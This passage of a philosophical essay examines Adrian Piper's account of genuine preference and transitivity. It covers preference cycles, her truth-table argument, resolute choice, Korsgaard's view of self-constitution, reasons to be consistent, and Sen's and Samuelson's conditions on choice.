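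This inference is doubtful. Suppose that Victor likes beans best, then vegetables, then rice, and that two canteens are serving whatever they have left, which is either beans or vegetables at one and either beans or rice at the other. He goes to the canteen where the worse meal is vegetables. He has turned down "beans or rice" without turning down beans, which he hopes to get. So even within a single preference, we can't always apply "not" to each part of the option someone turns down.

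### Keeping separate preferences apart

Piper does not let us combine terms from two separate preferences, a restriction she calls the No-Trespass Rule. We may reason about the options inside one pair of brackets, and about whole sentences of the form P_w(x.~y), but we may not move an option from one pair of brackets to another.

Piper needs the rule because without it, anyone who put three things in order would contradict herself. Bertram, another of her examples, prefers vegetables to rice and rice to beans. His first preference rejects rice and his second selects it, so if we could combine them, we would conclude that he selects rice and does not select rice. But Bertram makes no mistake in turning rice down when he could have vegetables and taking it when the alternative is beans.

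The rule also has a cost. Here is what we would get without it, from an ordinary ranking and from a cycle.

| Preferences | Everything selected and rejected |
|---|---|
| x over y, y over z, x over z | x, not y; y, not z; x, not z |
| x over y, y over z, z over x | x, not y; y, not z; z, not x |

Both rows contain "y" and "not y", so both are contradictory without the rule and neither is with it. We therefore cannot distinguish a cycle from an ordinary ranking by the notation alone. Someone with a cycle selects and rejects every option, but this doesn't show a contradiction, because they select each option over one rival and reject it in favor of another. The explanation of why Bertram doesn't contradict himself applies to them too. To find a contradiction in the cycle but not in the ranking, Piper needs a further principle about how one whole preference bears on another.

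### Five criteria and two abilities

Piper counts a preference as genuine if it is logically consistent, by which she means that it meets five criteria. An arrow means "if … then", and Axy means "x above y".

| Criterion | In notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | P_w(x.~y) → ~P_w(y.~x) | Someone who prefers x to y does not prefer y to x. |
| Connectivity | P_w[(x.~y) v (x v y)] v P_w[(y.~x) v (y v x)] | Of any two options, she prefers one or finds either acceptable. |
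| Irreflexivity | ~P_w(x.~x) | She does not prefer an option to itself. |
| Transitivity | [P_w(x.~y).P_w(y.~z)] → P_w(x.~z) | If she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. |
| Ordinality | P_w(Axy.Ayz), given transitive and asymmetric preferences among x, y and z | She ranks x above y and y above z, so that z comes lowest. |

Piper means these criteria to formalise two abilities that she thinks anyone must have in order to choose consciously and intentionally:

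- She can form the idea of one thing's ranking above another, and apply it consistently over a series of comparisons.
- While she compares two options, she remembers how they relate to the third.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives examples of people who each lack one of these abilities. Wallace remembers the result of every comparison but has no idea of one thing ranking above another. If he never forms that idea, we can't describe him as preferring anything. Rex has the idea but forgets his earlier comparisons.

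Few people dispute irreflexivity or, for strict preference, asymmetry. Connectivity is more controversial. The philosopher Mark Kaplan imagines someone who can choose either 75 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if an incumbent wins re-election. She knows only that the incumbent is ahead of the one other candidate. This makes the ticket worth more than 50 cents to her, but doesn't settle whether it is worth more than 75. Kaplan says that she is undecided rather than indifferent, because she has not judged the two options equally preferable.

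Piper replies that Kaplan's chooser is unable to decide because she lacks information, whereas true indecision means being torn between two options. Piper adds that the less able someone is to decide, the more we should relax the requirements on her choice. This is sensible, but it makes connectivity harder to treat as part of what a genuine preference is. Kaplan's chooser surely has a genuine preference for 75 cents over 10 cents, whatever she thinks of the ticket. Piper accepts that not every preference must satisfy all of her conditions, so a defender of cycles can ask why we may relax connectivity but not transitivity.

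Connectivity also depends on an unusual notion of indifference. Savage defines indifference between two options as preferring neither to the other. Piper calls this Stoic indifference and thinks it describes something closer to revulsion for both. She prefers an "Epicurean" notion, P_w(x v y), on which either option would be fine. This suits a choice between two desserts, but a patient who must have one of two equally painful operations may find neither fine and still be indifferent between them in the sense decision theorists need.

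### Rex's forgotten rankings

In *The Concept of a Genuine Preference*, Rex makes three comparisons at three different times. He prefers x to y, then y to z. By the third comparison he has forgotten how x and y relate to z, and he prefers z to x. Piper applies the transitivity criterion to these preferences repeatedly:

1. P_r(x.~y)
2. P_r(y.~z)
3. P_r(z.~x)
4. P_r(y.~x), from 2 and 3
5. P_r(z.~y), from 3 and 1
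6. P_r(x.~z), from 1 and 2
7. P_r(x.~x), from 1 and 4

Rex now prefers every option to every other, and by line 7 he prefers x to itself, which violates irreflexivity. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper could state the contradiction only in ordinary language, by saying that an option both was and was not preferred to another. She concluded there that Rex had not ranked the options at all. In her adaptation of Kant, "concepts without memory come up empty", and if Rex applies the idea of "ranking above" to everything, it no longer distinguishes one option from another.

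Line 7 is the closest we get in the calculus to a contradiction in what someone prefers. "x and not x" is inside one pair of brackets, so Rex can't appeal to the No-Trespass Rule. But he has never selected and rejected x in the same comparison. We attribute that attitude to him only because we applied transitivity to his preferences twice. Someone who doubts that preferences must be transitive will accept only lines 1 to 3.

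Piper gives a second derivation that uses asymmetry instead of irreflexivity. It is the usual derivation of a contradiction from a cycle, with the same two premises. None of its steps depends on the structure inside the brackets, so it would work just as well with x ≻ y in place of P_w(x.~y).

Piper objected that replacing the sentences in Wolff's version with single letters removes the cycle and the principle of transitivity. The same replacement removes them from her version too, so her new notation has no advantage over his on this point.

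Cycles also depend less on lapses of memory than Rex's story suggests. Mr S can remember all three of his comparisons and affirm them together, so he has the second of the abilities Piper requires. To explain his cycle, she has to say that he doesn't apply the idea of ranking consistently. Yet he gives the same verdict on each pair of posts every time, and for the same reason. His verdicts are inconsistent only if putting a above b and b above c already commits him to putting a above c. Someone who consistently applies an idea such as "beats" in rock, paper, scissors gets a cycle. Piper's two abilities therefore guarantee transitivity only if the idea the person applies is itself transitive.

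### Gertrude's ice cream

Gertrude, who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla for its sweetness, vanilla to coffee for its taste and coffee to chocolate for its texture, has not forgotten anything either. Piper traces her apparent cycle to her failure to rank those three properties. With a, b and c for chocolate, vanilla and coffee, she then symbolises Gertrude's preferences as

P_g(a.~a).P_g(b.~b).P_g(c.~c).

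Gertrude wants each flavour for one of its properties, and wants something other than that flavour for a different property. Piper concludes that Gertrude's preferences violate irreflexivity and are formally self-contradictory.

This conclusion is too strong, because the formula leaves out Gertrude's reasons. She wants chocolate for its sweetness and something other than chocolate for its texture. Piper's own standard of consistency says only that a thing can't both have and lack a property "in one and the same respect", and sweetness and texture are different respects. To derive "a and not a" from Gertrude's actual preferences, we would also have to either apply transitivity or take "a" from one pair of brackets and "not a" from another, which the No-Trespass Rule forbids. Piper was right to say earlier that Gertrude's ranking was not a typical cycle.

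Her remedy is more useful than her diagnosis. Gertrude should first decide which properties matter most. Suppose that she puts sweetness above taste and taste above texture. Writing Sa for the sweetness of chocolate, Tb for the taste of vanilla and Rc for the texture of coffee, Piper derives the new preferences

P_g(Sa.~Tb).P_g(Tb.~Rc).P_g(Sa.~Rc).

Gertrude now ranks chocolate above vanilla and vanilla above coffee, and she has given up her preference for coffee over chocolate. We can think of her as going by sweetness first and using taste only to break ties. Chocolate beats both vanilla and coffee on sweetness. Vanilla and coffee are equally sweet, so she ranks vanilla above coffee on taste.

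Mr S can't remove his cycle so easily. If he always puts rank above salary, he must take a full professorship over an associate post however badly it pays. If he always puts salary first, he must accept the lowest rank for an extra dollar. He wants to trade some of either for enough of the other, so he needs to decide how much salary a higher rank is worth. An order of importance is also not enough if the chooser ignores small differences. Tversky's participants put the odds before the payoff and still chose in circles, because they ignored small differences in the odds.

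The logicians Dick de Jongh and Fenrong Liu, who independently arrived at a similar analysis of strict preference, handle such cases with an ordered list of conditions. Alice, who is choosing a house, cares first about low cost, then about quality, then about the neighbourhood. Of two options, she prefers the one that meets the first condition on which they differ. If both houses are cheap and neither is of good quality, she prefers the one in the nicer neighbourhood. Piper objects that de Jongh and Liu order the conditions with ">", the mathematical symbol she wants to keep out of the theory of preference. She also thinks that conditions on which the houses do not differ do not belong in a definition of strict preference.

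But de Jongh and Liu's list explains why Alice's preferences are transitive, which Piper's calculus does not do. Suppose Alice prefers house x to y and y to z. Consider the first condition on which the three houses are not all alike. On that condition x does at least as well as y, and y at least as well as z, so x must meet it and z must fail it. Alice therefore prefers x to z. This argument applies only to people who use such a list to choose, and only if each house clearly meets or fails each condition. For them, transitivity follows from how they form their preferences, so we don't have to add it as a requirement.

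### Deriving transitivity from vertical consistency

Piper also tries to support transitivity with a more general requirement, vertical consistency. Roughly, someone who recognises a thing under one concept must also recognise it under the concepts that the first one implies. If a is F, then, if all Fs are Gs, a is G. She presents the transitivity of one person's preferences as an instance of this:

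[P_s(a.~b).P_s(b.~c)] → {(∀w)(∀x)(∀y)(∀z)[(P_w(x.~y).P_w(y.~z)) → P_w(x.~z)] → P_s(a.~c)}.

The symbol ∀ means "for every". In words, suppose s prefers a to b and b to c. If everyone who prefers a first thing to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third, then s prefers a to c.

This formula is a truth of logic. The part that begins "if everyone" is the general rule of transitivity, so the formula means only that if preferences are always transitive, then so are the preferences of s. Mr S satisfies it despite his cycle, because his preferences make the general rule false, and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true.

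We can test how much vertical consistency contributes by replacing transitivity with the rule that everyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers z to x. Then s, who prefers a to b and b to c, must prefer c to a. This is as good an instance of vertical consistency as Piper's, but it requires cyclic preferences. Vertical consistency requires people to apply the rules they accept to particular cases, but it doesn't determine whether they should accept transitivity.

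It does count against people with a cycle who think that preferences should be transitive, as most of Tversky's participants did. Someone who believes that all rational preferences are transitive, and that his own are rational, has to conclude that he prefers a to c if he prefers a to b and b to c. If he finds that he prefers c to a, he has to give up one of his preferences or one of his beliefs. He could give up the belief that all rational preferences are transitive, which a defender of cycles never held.

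### Truth tables for preferences

Piper is wrong to say in the same chapter that transitivity and acyclicity are logically equivalent. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z but is indifferent between x and z violates transitivity without having a cycle.

Piper's argument uses a version of the truth table, the method by which logicians check whether a complex sentence comes out true however we assign truth and falsity to its parts. She assigns these values to the options themselves. An option is "true" if the person selects it and "false" if she rejects it, so P_w(x.~y) is true when x is true and y is false. She then compares two conditionals:

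- Transitivity: if P_w(x.~y) and P_w(y.~z), then P_w(x.~z).
- Acyclicity: if P_w(x.~y) and P_w(y.~z), then not P_w(z.~x).

She finds that neither can be false on any assignment, and concludes that they are equivalent.

But the table gives y the same value in both preferences. P_w(x.~y) is true only if y is false, and P_w(y.~z) is true only if y is true, so the two preferences are never true together. The "if" part of each conditional is therefore always false, which makes both conditionals true whatever comes after "then". By the same method, we could prove that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z prefers z to x, and that this claim is equivalent to transitivity.

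Piper calls her tables "occasional" because they are reliable only when each option keeps the same value in every preference being compared. She assumes that a consistent agent's options satisfy this condition, but it fails for anyone who ranks three options. Bertram has to reject rice in favour of vegetables and select rice over beans. By holding the value of rice fixed, the table in effect combines the contents of his two preferences, which the No-Trespass Rule was meant to prevent.

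The result also conflicts with her claim elsewhere in the chapter that transitivity is not a tautology. In her table, transitivity is true on every assignment, which makes it a tautology. She says that if it were one, cyclic orderings would be logically impossible, yet people do produce them.

Acyclicity and transitivity are equivalent for someone who strictly prefers one option in every pair. The general claim fails because Piper's connectivity criterion allows indifference. She repeats the claim in a footnote to *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, where she also calls acyclicity Sen's "weaker concept" and describes it as not as much weaker as it may seem. If the two conditions were equivalent, neither would be weaker. The mistake doesn't affect her argument about Rex, which uses no truth tables.

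Piper uses another table to argue that indifference need not be transitive. Her example is convincing. Someone may be indifferent between cherries and apples and between apples and peaches, but prefer peaches to cherries, even if she cares only about flavour. However, the table supports the conclusion for the wrong reason. It makes "cherries or apples" and "apples or peaches" true, and "cherries or peaches" false, by supposing that only apples are acceptable, but someone who would accept only apples is not indifferent between apples and cherries.

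No utility function can represent the preferences of the person in this example, because they are not transitive. Piper welcomes a notion of indifference that allows such cases. In this respect she asks less of people than von Neumann and Morgenstern do, since their transitivity axiom covers indifference as well as strict preference.

The Berlin Journal of Philosophy's *Online Critique Symposium on Rationality and the Structure of the Self* contains comments on the book's second volume by Paul Guyer and Richard Bradley, with a reply by Piper. Piper reports in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* (2008) that Cambridge University Press accepted the work after more than thirty referees had refused to read it, and that both volumes first appeared as open-access e-books in May 2008. The second volume prints extracts from referees' reports. One referee, quoted in *Anonymous Praise from the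 Referees of Cambridge University Press*, could not rule out formal problems with the calculus but wrote, "I didn't see any". Another, quoted in Adrian Piper Research Archive Foundation's *Anonymous Praise for Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, called her criticisms of decision theory "judicious". Praise printed in the book itself is weak evidence for its arguments, and the first referee missed the formal problem with the truth tables.

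### Transitivity as part of what "preference" means

Piper's better defence of transitivity, which needs neither the truth tables nor vertical consistency, is that transitivity is part of what it means to have a genuine preference. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* explains that someone who ranks F above G, and G above H, has in doing so ranked F above H, without making a further decision. Similarly, if I tell you that Ann is Bob's mother and that Bob is Carol's father, I have thereby told you that Ann is Carol's grandmother.

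The concept of a genuine preference is a rule that stays the same over time, although a person applies it at particular times and may apply it badly. If someone asserts one thing and then its opposite, we may conclude that she has no intelligible belief. Similarly, Piper says, if someone picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, we may conclude that she has no genuine preference.

Piper can therefore accept the experiments showing that people select in circles, and still hold that nobody has a cycle of genuine preferences, because her definition of a genuine preference rules it out. The contradiction still depends on transitivity and asymmetry, but they are now part of that definition, so we don't need to prove them from the laws of logic.

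The defence works well if preferring means ranking, since nobody can rank three posts in a circle, but less well if it only means favouring one option when comparing two. Mr S can agree that he has no ranking, and so no genuine preferences among the posts, and still favour a over b, b over c and c over a. The definition does not show that those three attitudes contradict one another.

Piper criticised decision theorists for using axioms to exclude cycles from their theory when cycles still occur in the world. Her definition is open to the same criticism. She anticipates this and replies that her criteria, unlike the axioms, reflect the limits of what is logically possible. But her criteria show only that a cycle cannot satisfy a definition that excludes cycles. Similarly, if we defined a steadfast preference as one that lasts at least a year, nobody could have a steadfast preference that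 lasted only a month. That would not make a month-long preference contradictory or give anyone a reason to keep it for longer.

Piper also describes a genuine preference as a "rationally considered" one, in contrast with "a sudden and mercurial yen". Many cyclic preferences may be whims of this kind, and Rex's third choice comes from forgetting. But if someone has looked at her three preferences together, understood that they form a cycle, and kept them for reasons she can give, then she has considered them, and Piper can call them irrational only by relying on transitivity again.

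The definition needs a reason for Mr S to want genuine preferences rather than the attitudes he already has. Piper's reason is that without this kind of consistency, Mr S could not be a unified agent, someone whose choices at different times belong to one self.

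## Consistency as a condition of agency over time

Piper argues that consistency is part of what someone needs to be an agent at all, whereas decision theorists usually assume there is an agent and ask whether her preferences are consistent. If Piper is right, Mr S has a reason to get rid of his cyclic preferences even if nobody offers to trade with him.

### Consistency in what a person recognises

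The argument starts with how people recognise things before turning to choice. At any moment a person uses many concepts, often without being aware of them. Piper calls the whole set the person's perspective and holds that it must meet two requirements.

Horizontal consistency means that the concepts contradict neither themselves nor one another. It excludes a desire "for the martini and not the martini", or the thought that Clive and not Clive is the best cyclist in town. We can't tell what someone with that desire wants or whom someone with that thought admires, and Piper thinks they can't either.

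Vertical consistency concerns the links between a concept and the concepts it implies. Someone who recognises that a pencil is three-dimensional, and that three-dimensional things have length, must also recognise that the pencil has length. Not every chain of descriptions works like this. Even if red is fashionable this year, a red pencil need not be fashionable, just as a red fire engine need not be. Vertical consistency also does not require a person to know everything that is true of the pencil.

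Piper argues that neither requirement can hold without the other. A concept with no links to other concepts would be like a noise invented for a single occasion. And if the links led to contradictory descriptions of a thing, we could not identify it.

### From recognising to acting

Piper connects these requirements with agency through self-consciousness. Her argument has roughly four steps:

1. To act intentionally, a person must see her experiences as her own and as partly depending on her.
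2. To see them in this way, she must be able to bring whatever she recognises under one very general concept, that of something she experiences.
3. She can do that only if she can recognise things at all, which requires horizontal and vertical consistency.
4. So someone who lacks both kinds of consistency cannot act as an agent.

To support the first step, Piper imagines a person who lacks the concept of her own experience. This person might notice something red without thinking that she was seeing it. She would mistake a lapse of memory for a gap in the history of the world, and her own actions for movements caused by outside forces. She would see everything as done to her, so it would never occur to her to change anything.

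This is a good argument that agents need some conception of themselves, but it supports only a modest requirement of consistency. Someone whose concepts were in complete chaos could not recognise any experience as hers, but someone with one contradiction among thousands of concepts could still recognise most of her experiences as her own.

Both requirements also apply to a single moment. Piper allows that someone could meet them today and again next year with almost entirely different concepts. She thinks a permanent disposition holds an agent together over time. In *Pseudorationality*, she calls this disposition literal self-preservation, meaning that it keeps the self intelligible when facts threaten it. In her view it is more basic than any desire, because only an already unified agent can desire anything.

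She illustrates it with a story by Henry James. A young Roman count digs up a pagan statue and finds himself compelled to worship it every night. The rituals are harmless, but they make no sense to him alongside his other habits and desires, and he lets his wife bury the statue again.

### People who fall short

Piper thinks all normal human beings are rational to some degree, but she does not expect them to be fully consistent. When something doesn't fit their view of the world or of themselves, they often hide the misfit instead of changing their view. They may do this through rationalisation, stretching their principles to cover what they want to do, or through denial, remaining unaware of something an impartial observer could see.

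Piper's example of denial is a friend she calls Joan. Joan was reading in bed one night in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when the bed tipped sharply upwards. She did not remember this until a few days later, when she heard on the weather report that New England had had a major earthquake at that moment. Joan thought she had forgotten the tipping because she could not explain it. Piper thinks Joan never consciously experienced it, because she had no wider concept to place it under. The story is weak evidence for this, since Joan's later memory suggests that she had registered something at the time.

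Whatever happened to Joan, the case raises a difficulty for Piper's two requirements. On her account, denial protects vertical consistency by leaving things out. Mr S could protect his own consistency the same way, by never thinking about the assistant post and the full professorship together. Piper rightly calls this kind of consistency an illusion, but we can recognize the illusion only by looking at what the person has left out, not by checking whether the concepts she uses are consistent.

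Another difficulty is that Mr S is plainly an agent despite his cyclic preferences. He compares posts, gives reasons and signs contracts. If agency requires only modest consistency, he already has enough, and if it requires complete consistency, hardly anyone is an agent. Davidson's account of interpretation faced a similar problem.

The best reply open to Piper is that unity comes in degrees. She says the unity of the self is under threat only when too many experiences violate her requirements. A cycle would then make Mr S slightly less unified than he could be. That gives him some reason to remove it, but a weak one if the cycle concerns only three jobs.

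### Keeping to a plan

Inconsistency is more obviously harmful when a person has to carry out a plan. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen studied people who plan one thing and later prefer another. Piper illustrates McClennen's account with Irene, who wants to diet but knows that she will later want to give up. She could ask her dentist to wire her jaw shut. The numbers represent how good each outcome seems to her when she plans and at dinner.

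| Outcome | When she plans | At dinner |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps to the diet | 5 | 3 |
| She has her jaw wired shut | 4 | 1 |
| She abandons the diet | 1 | 5 |

Irene can approach the decision in three ways:

- A myopic chooser treats each decision as if it were the only one. Irene plans to diet, but at dinner she prefers to eat, so she abandons the plan.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do later and plans around it. Irene sees that she would abandon the diet, so she compares a wired jaw with an abandoned diet, and calls the dentist.
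- A resolute chooser adopts a plan and later acts on it because she adopted it. Irene plans to diet and does so.

She rates the resolute plan above the dentist's wire both when she plans (5 to 4) and at dinner (3 to 1). McClennen argues that the sophisticated chooser wastes money, effort and freedom on controlling herself. A resolute chooser can still change her plan if she learns something new or her circumstances change.

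Dinner is the hard moment for Irene, because she would now rather eat, her jaw is not wired, and it is too late for the dentist to help. If only what can still happen matters, she should eat. McClennen calls this assumption separability, and Gustafsson relies on it in his upfront money pump. McClennen thinks we should reject it. He points out that if separability were true, someone who tossed a coin to decide between two equally good options would have no reason to accept the result, because she decided to abide by the coin in the past.

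A defender of separability can answer that she has no reason to refuse the result either, so she may as well accept it. Irene, by contrast, has a reason to break her plan. She needs a reason to give weight to a past decision when she would now prefer to do something else.

### Phoebe's resolution

McClennen justifies resoluteness by its benefits. Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* offers a justification that applies whether or not resoluteness maximises utility. In Piper's example, Phoebe resolves to drive her sick friend Timothy to hospital. When the time comes, she is inclined to pay for a limousine instead, which would burden her less overall. Nothing else has changed, and she has learned nothing new. Piper says Phoebe still has a reason to drive him, because acting on her resolution preserves a unified and coherent self.

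Piper later adds that a paid driver cannot give Timothy the reassurance of a friend's company. Because Phoebe has committed herself to being his friend, she should act as if she had resolved to drive him, even if she never made that resolution.

Phoebe's reason to drive Timothy seems to come mostly from their friendship. Suppose she had first resolved to hire the limousine, and then felt that she ought to drive him herself. If keeping a resolution were what mattered, she would have as much reason to hire the limousine as she had to drive in the original case. Most of us would tell her to drive. Piper can agree, because Phoebe's commitment to her friend came before either plan, but then her reason to drive is that Timothy needs a friend with him.

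Breaking one resolution would also do little harm to Phoebe's unity, though she could hardly plan anything if she broke nearly all of them. In this respect, being a unified person may be like Tenenbaum and Raffman's project of writing a book. Phoebe would then have a reason to keep enough of her resolutions, but that may not be a reason to keep this one.

### Whether resoluteness rules out cycles

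Piper goes further and claims that McClennen's resolute choice and her own notion of a genuine preference are psychologically equivalent. To keep to a plan, a person must rank it above the alternatives and remember that she did. Conversely, Piper thinks that a person who ranks her options consistently and remembers the ranking will be disposed to act on it.

Dennis, another dieter, is her example of someone who fails to do this. At first he prefers dieting to having his jaw wired. Later he prefers having it wired to breaking his diet, and at dinner he prefers breaking his diet to keeping it. Piper treats these preferences as a cycle and resoluteness as the cure.

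But we get the same circle from Irene's table if we take the first two comparisons from the time of planning and the third from dinner. Her ranking is transitive at each time, since she ranks diet first, wire second and abandon third when she plans, and abandon first, diet second and wire third at dinner. Dennis's preferences may therefore show only that he changed his mind, whereas Mr S holds all three of his preferences at once.

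Resoluteness fills a gap in decision theory that Piper pointed out. Someone who must keep to her earlier rankings unless something relevant changes can't excuse a cycle of choices as a mere change of mind.

However, a person can be resolute and still have a cycle. Faced with the upfront pump, Mr S might resolve to keep the assistant post and refuse every offer, while still judging the associate post better. Piper could reply that she counts resolves as preferences, so in her sense Mr S now prefers the assistant post. But he would still judge the associate post better, and the other two judgments in his cycle would also remain.

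### What a person with a cycle should do

Piper's remedy for a preference cycle is to act only on genuine preferences. This means that the person recalls her earlier rankings, finds one that she does not hold on reflection, and keeps to the rest. The forgetful Rex can do this easily, because he can withdraw his third comparison once he remembers the first two.

Mr S has forgotten nothing, so he has to think about the posts themselves. He may decide that he was too impressed by the extra $1,000, and that the full professorship is better than the assistant post. His ranking is then a, b, c, and he refuses when the department head offers him the assistant post. But he may still hold all three preferences after thinking it over, and neither the aim of being consistent nor the money pump gives him a reason to drop one in particular.

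He could keep the rankings he formed first, since resolute choosers give priority to earlier plans, but the result would then depend on the order in which he happened to compare the posts. If he had started with b and c, then compared c and a, he would keep those two preferences and give up a over b. Ramsey made a similar complaint about choices that break his laws of preference.

Mr S can act like a unified agent without ranking the posts. If he resolves, before rolling Fishburn's die, to keep whichever post it gives him, he can refuse to pay for a swap. This suggests that acting as one agent over time depends more on keeping to plans than on having transitive preferences.

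### Korsgaard on becoming one agent

Christine Korsgaard, another philosopher in the Kantian tradition, thinks that people unify themselves by how they act. Chappell (2010), in *Book Review. Self-Constitution*, explains this view from Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009). An animal acts on instinct, but a person can notice an impulse to run and ask whether she should. This awareness divides her from her impulses. To answer the question, she needs a principle of her own, and when she acts on it she is the author of the action. If she only follows impulses, Korsgaard says, she is "a mere heap" of them.

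Korsgaard's example is Jeremy, a student who gets nothing done because he is always leaving one thing halfway through to start on another that has caught his attention. Piper describes a disposition that must already be in place before a person can want anything, whereas Korsgaard thinks a person has to keep producing her unity as long as she lives.

Korsgaard also discusses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist who expects to become conservative when he is old and rich. He draws up a plan to give away his land, arranges that only his wife can release him from it, and makes her promise never to do so. Korsgaard asks why, if his wife can hold to the plan, he can't do so himself. As Chappell explains, Korsgaard thinks the nobleman should decide now whether his later views are justified, instead of just predicting them, and so decide which self he identifies with.

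This is better advice than merely telling him to be consistent, because he would be consistent whether he gave up socialism now or stayed a socialist all his life. To decide between them, he has to consider whether he should keep the land.

Mr S is not much like Jeremy, because he acts on a principle. He chooses rank over a small difference in salary but not over a large one, and he does so every time. But his principle only compares posts in pairs, so he can't use it to decide which of the three to take. Korsgaard can fairly say that he needs a better principle for that decision, but not that he acts on impulse.

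Chappell raises a more general doubt, drawn from Martha Nussbaum and Bernard Williams. Sometimes a person's values conflict because different things really are worth caring about, and it may then be rational to stay conflicted. James's count illustrates the danger of valuing unity too highly. It mattered little that he lost his impulse to worship a statue, but an impulse to treat his servants better might have fitted his old habits just as badly.

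### Whether there is a reason to be consistent

In "Why Be Rational?" (2005), Niko Kolodny doubts that we have any reason to be consistent as such. According to Daoust (2020), Kolodny thinks that what matters in belief is having true beliefs. The man with contradictory beliefs about a shop should give up one of them because of the evidence about the shop's hours. Once he has followed that evidence, he doesn't need a further reason to be consistent. Similarly, if an extra $1,000 is not worth two steps in rank, that is enough reason for Mr S to stop preferring the assistant post.

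One reply is that inconsistent people at least go against reasons they think they have, but a person can be wrong about what reasons he has. A review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* finds his case against this reply convincing, and agrees that there seems to be no good answer to why we should always comply with requirements of this kind. According to Daoust, Broome is convinced that people ought to have consistent beliefs but cannot find a satisfactory argument for this. By contrast, *Are There Reasons to Be Rational?* argues that anyone who treats reasons as basic should accept that there are reasons to be rational.

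McClennen's examples show that people usually have practical reasons to be fairly consistent, since someone who keeps abandoning her plans wastes time and money. These reasons vary with the case. They are strong for a dieter but weak for someone whose preferences cycle among three holidays she will never take.

Piper and Korsgaard hope for something firmer, a requirement that applies to everyone who acts. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim or standard is supposed to be essential to agency. If consistency is such a standard, the shmagent can admit that she isn't an agent and ask why she should be one.

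The usual answer is that nobody can opt out of agency, because even asking Enoch's question is an action. Enoch replies that someone who could not stop playing chess might still have no reason to try to win. Nobody can seriously consider giving up all coherent thought, so his reply is strongest against demands for more consistency than we need to act at all. Mr S, for example, can keep his cyclic preferences and carry on much as before.

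Consistency may also be a preference that some people have and others lack. McClennen considers people who like to choose in line with their earlier choices, but he does not base his theory on them. Piper agrees with that decision, because she thinks a person must be a unified self before she can like or dislike anything. Her view is plausible for the basic coherence that agency requires, but people can reasonably differ in how much further consistency they want. Someone whose favourite music changes with her mood may not want to settle on one kind, while someone else may find a cycle in her preferences as uncomfortable as Savage found his.

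### Consistent people with bad aims

If Korsgaard is right that good action is action that unifies the agent, wicked people should be badly unified. Chappell considers obvious counterexamples such as Richard III and Vito Corleone of *The Godfather*, who are frighteningly effective, but replies that they are fictional and that real villains are often ineffectual. Hitler, for example, did not get up until ten and spent his mornings ranting at his generals. In a footnote, Chappell thanks Parfit for querying this claim and concedes that Hitler may have been more effectual in the 1930s. Even if most wicked people were disorganised, a single well-organised one would show that a person can be unified without being good.

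Chappell finds the painter Gauguin a harder case for Korsgaard. If he leaves his family to paint in Tahiti, he seems to become more fully the person he wants to be by doing something wrong.

Piper claims resolute choice discourages all free riding, which means enjoying the benefits of a rule that others keep while breaking it oneself. She thinks a tax evader who breaks his commitments loses touch with himself as well as with other people. That may be true of someone who once meant to pay, but a man who decided at twenty never to pay tax, and has kept to that plan, has broken no resolution of his own. Piper would point to his implicit obligations as a citizen, but he may never have accepted them. In the next chapter she herself declines to derive morality from rationality.

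The department head is also a consistent agent. He prefers more money to less, plans his offers in advance and carries them out. His preferences contain no cycle, and his fault is that he cheats Mr S.

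## Consistency conditions on choice that do without utility

The department head is consistent in a sense that economists have studied in detail. They ask only whether a person's choices from different menus are consistent with one another, not whether she is a unified agent. They describe her by a choice function, which gives the option or options she would accept from each menu. If she would be equally happy with tea or coffee, the function gives both, even though she will drink only one. It must normally give at least one option from every menu.

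### Conditions on what a person accepts

Sen gave the first two of these conditions their names, and Paul Samuelson introduced the third:

- α: if she accepts x from a menu, she also accepts x from any smaller menu that includes it.
- β: if she accepts both x and y from a menu, and accepts y from a larger menu that contains the first, she accepts x from the larger menu too.
- The weak axiom of revealed preference: if she accepts x and rejects y from one menu, she does not accept y from any menu that includes x.

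Choosing the fastest runner satisfies all three conditions. The fastest girl in a school is also the fastest in her class, as α requires. If two girls tie for fastest in their class and one of them is the fastest in the school, then so is the other, as β requires.

The weak axiom is equivalent to α and β together. Suppose someone breaks the weak axiom by accepting x and rejecting y from one menu, but accepting y from another that includes x. If she satisfies α, she accepts both from the menu {x, y}. She then breaks β, because she accepts x but not y from the first menu. Conversely, someone who breaks α accepts x from a large menu but rejects it from a smaller one in favour of some y. Someone who breaks β accepts x and y from a small menu, but y and not x from a larger one. Both people reject x in favour of y from one menu and accept x from another that includes y, which breaks the weak axiom.

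None of these conditions is stated in terms of utility, or even preference. Yet Kenneth Arrow proved in 1959 that a person's choices from all finite menus satisfy the weak axiom exactly when there is a single complete and transitive ranking such that she accepts exactly the highest-ranked options on each menu. Sen showed in 1971 that this holds even if she does not face every finite menu, as long as she faces every menu of two or three options.

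We rank x at least as high as y if she accepts x from {x, y}. This ranking is complete because she accepts something from every pair. It is also transitive. Suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and that she chooses from all three. If she accepts z, she must also accept y, because otherwise she would reject y in favour of z here but accept y from {y, z}. Likewise, if she accepts y, she must accept x. So she accepts x in every case, and by α she also accepts x from {x, z}.

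A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has a utility function, so anyone who satisfies α and β on a finite set chooses exactly as someone would who maximised utility. The two standards differ only for some infinite sets. Suppose a man ranks jobs by salary and uses length of holiday only to break ties, and both can take any real value. His ranking is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it. Each salary would need its own interval of utilities, and each interval would contain a different fraction, but there are more real numbers than fractions.

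Samuelson introduced the weak axiom in 1938 to free the theory of the consumer from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept". In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that a consumer who satisfies a stronger version of the axiom chooses as if maximising a utility function. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, remark that this could look like "a pathetic collapse" of Samuelson's project, though economists should have expected it. We can still use the axioms to identify which choices would show that someone is not maximising any utility function over the options as we have described them.

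### Mr S and the full menu

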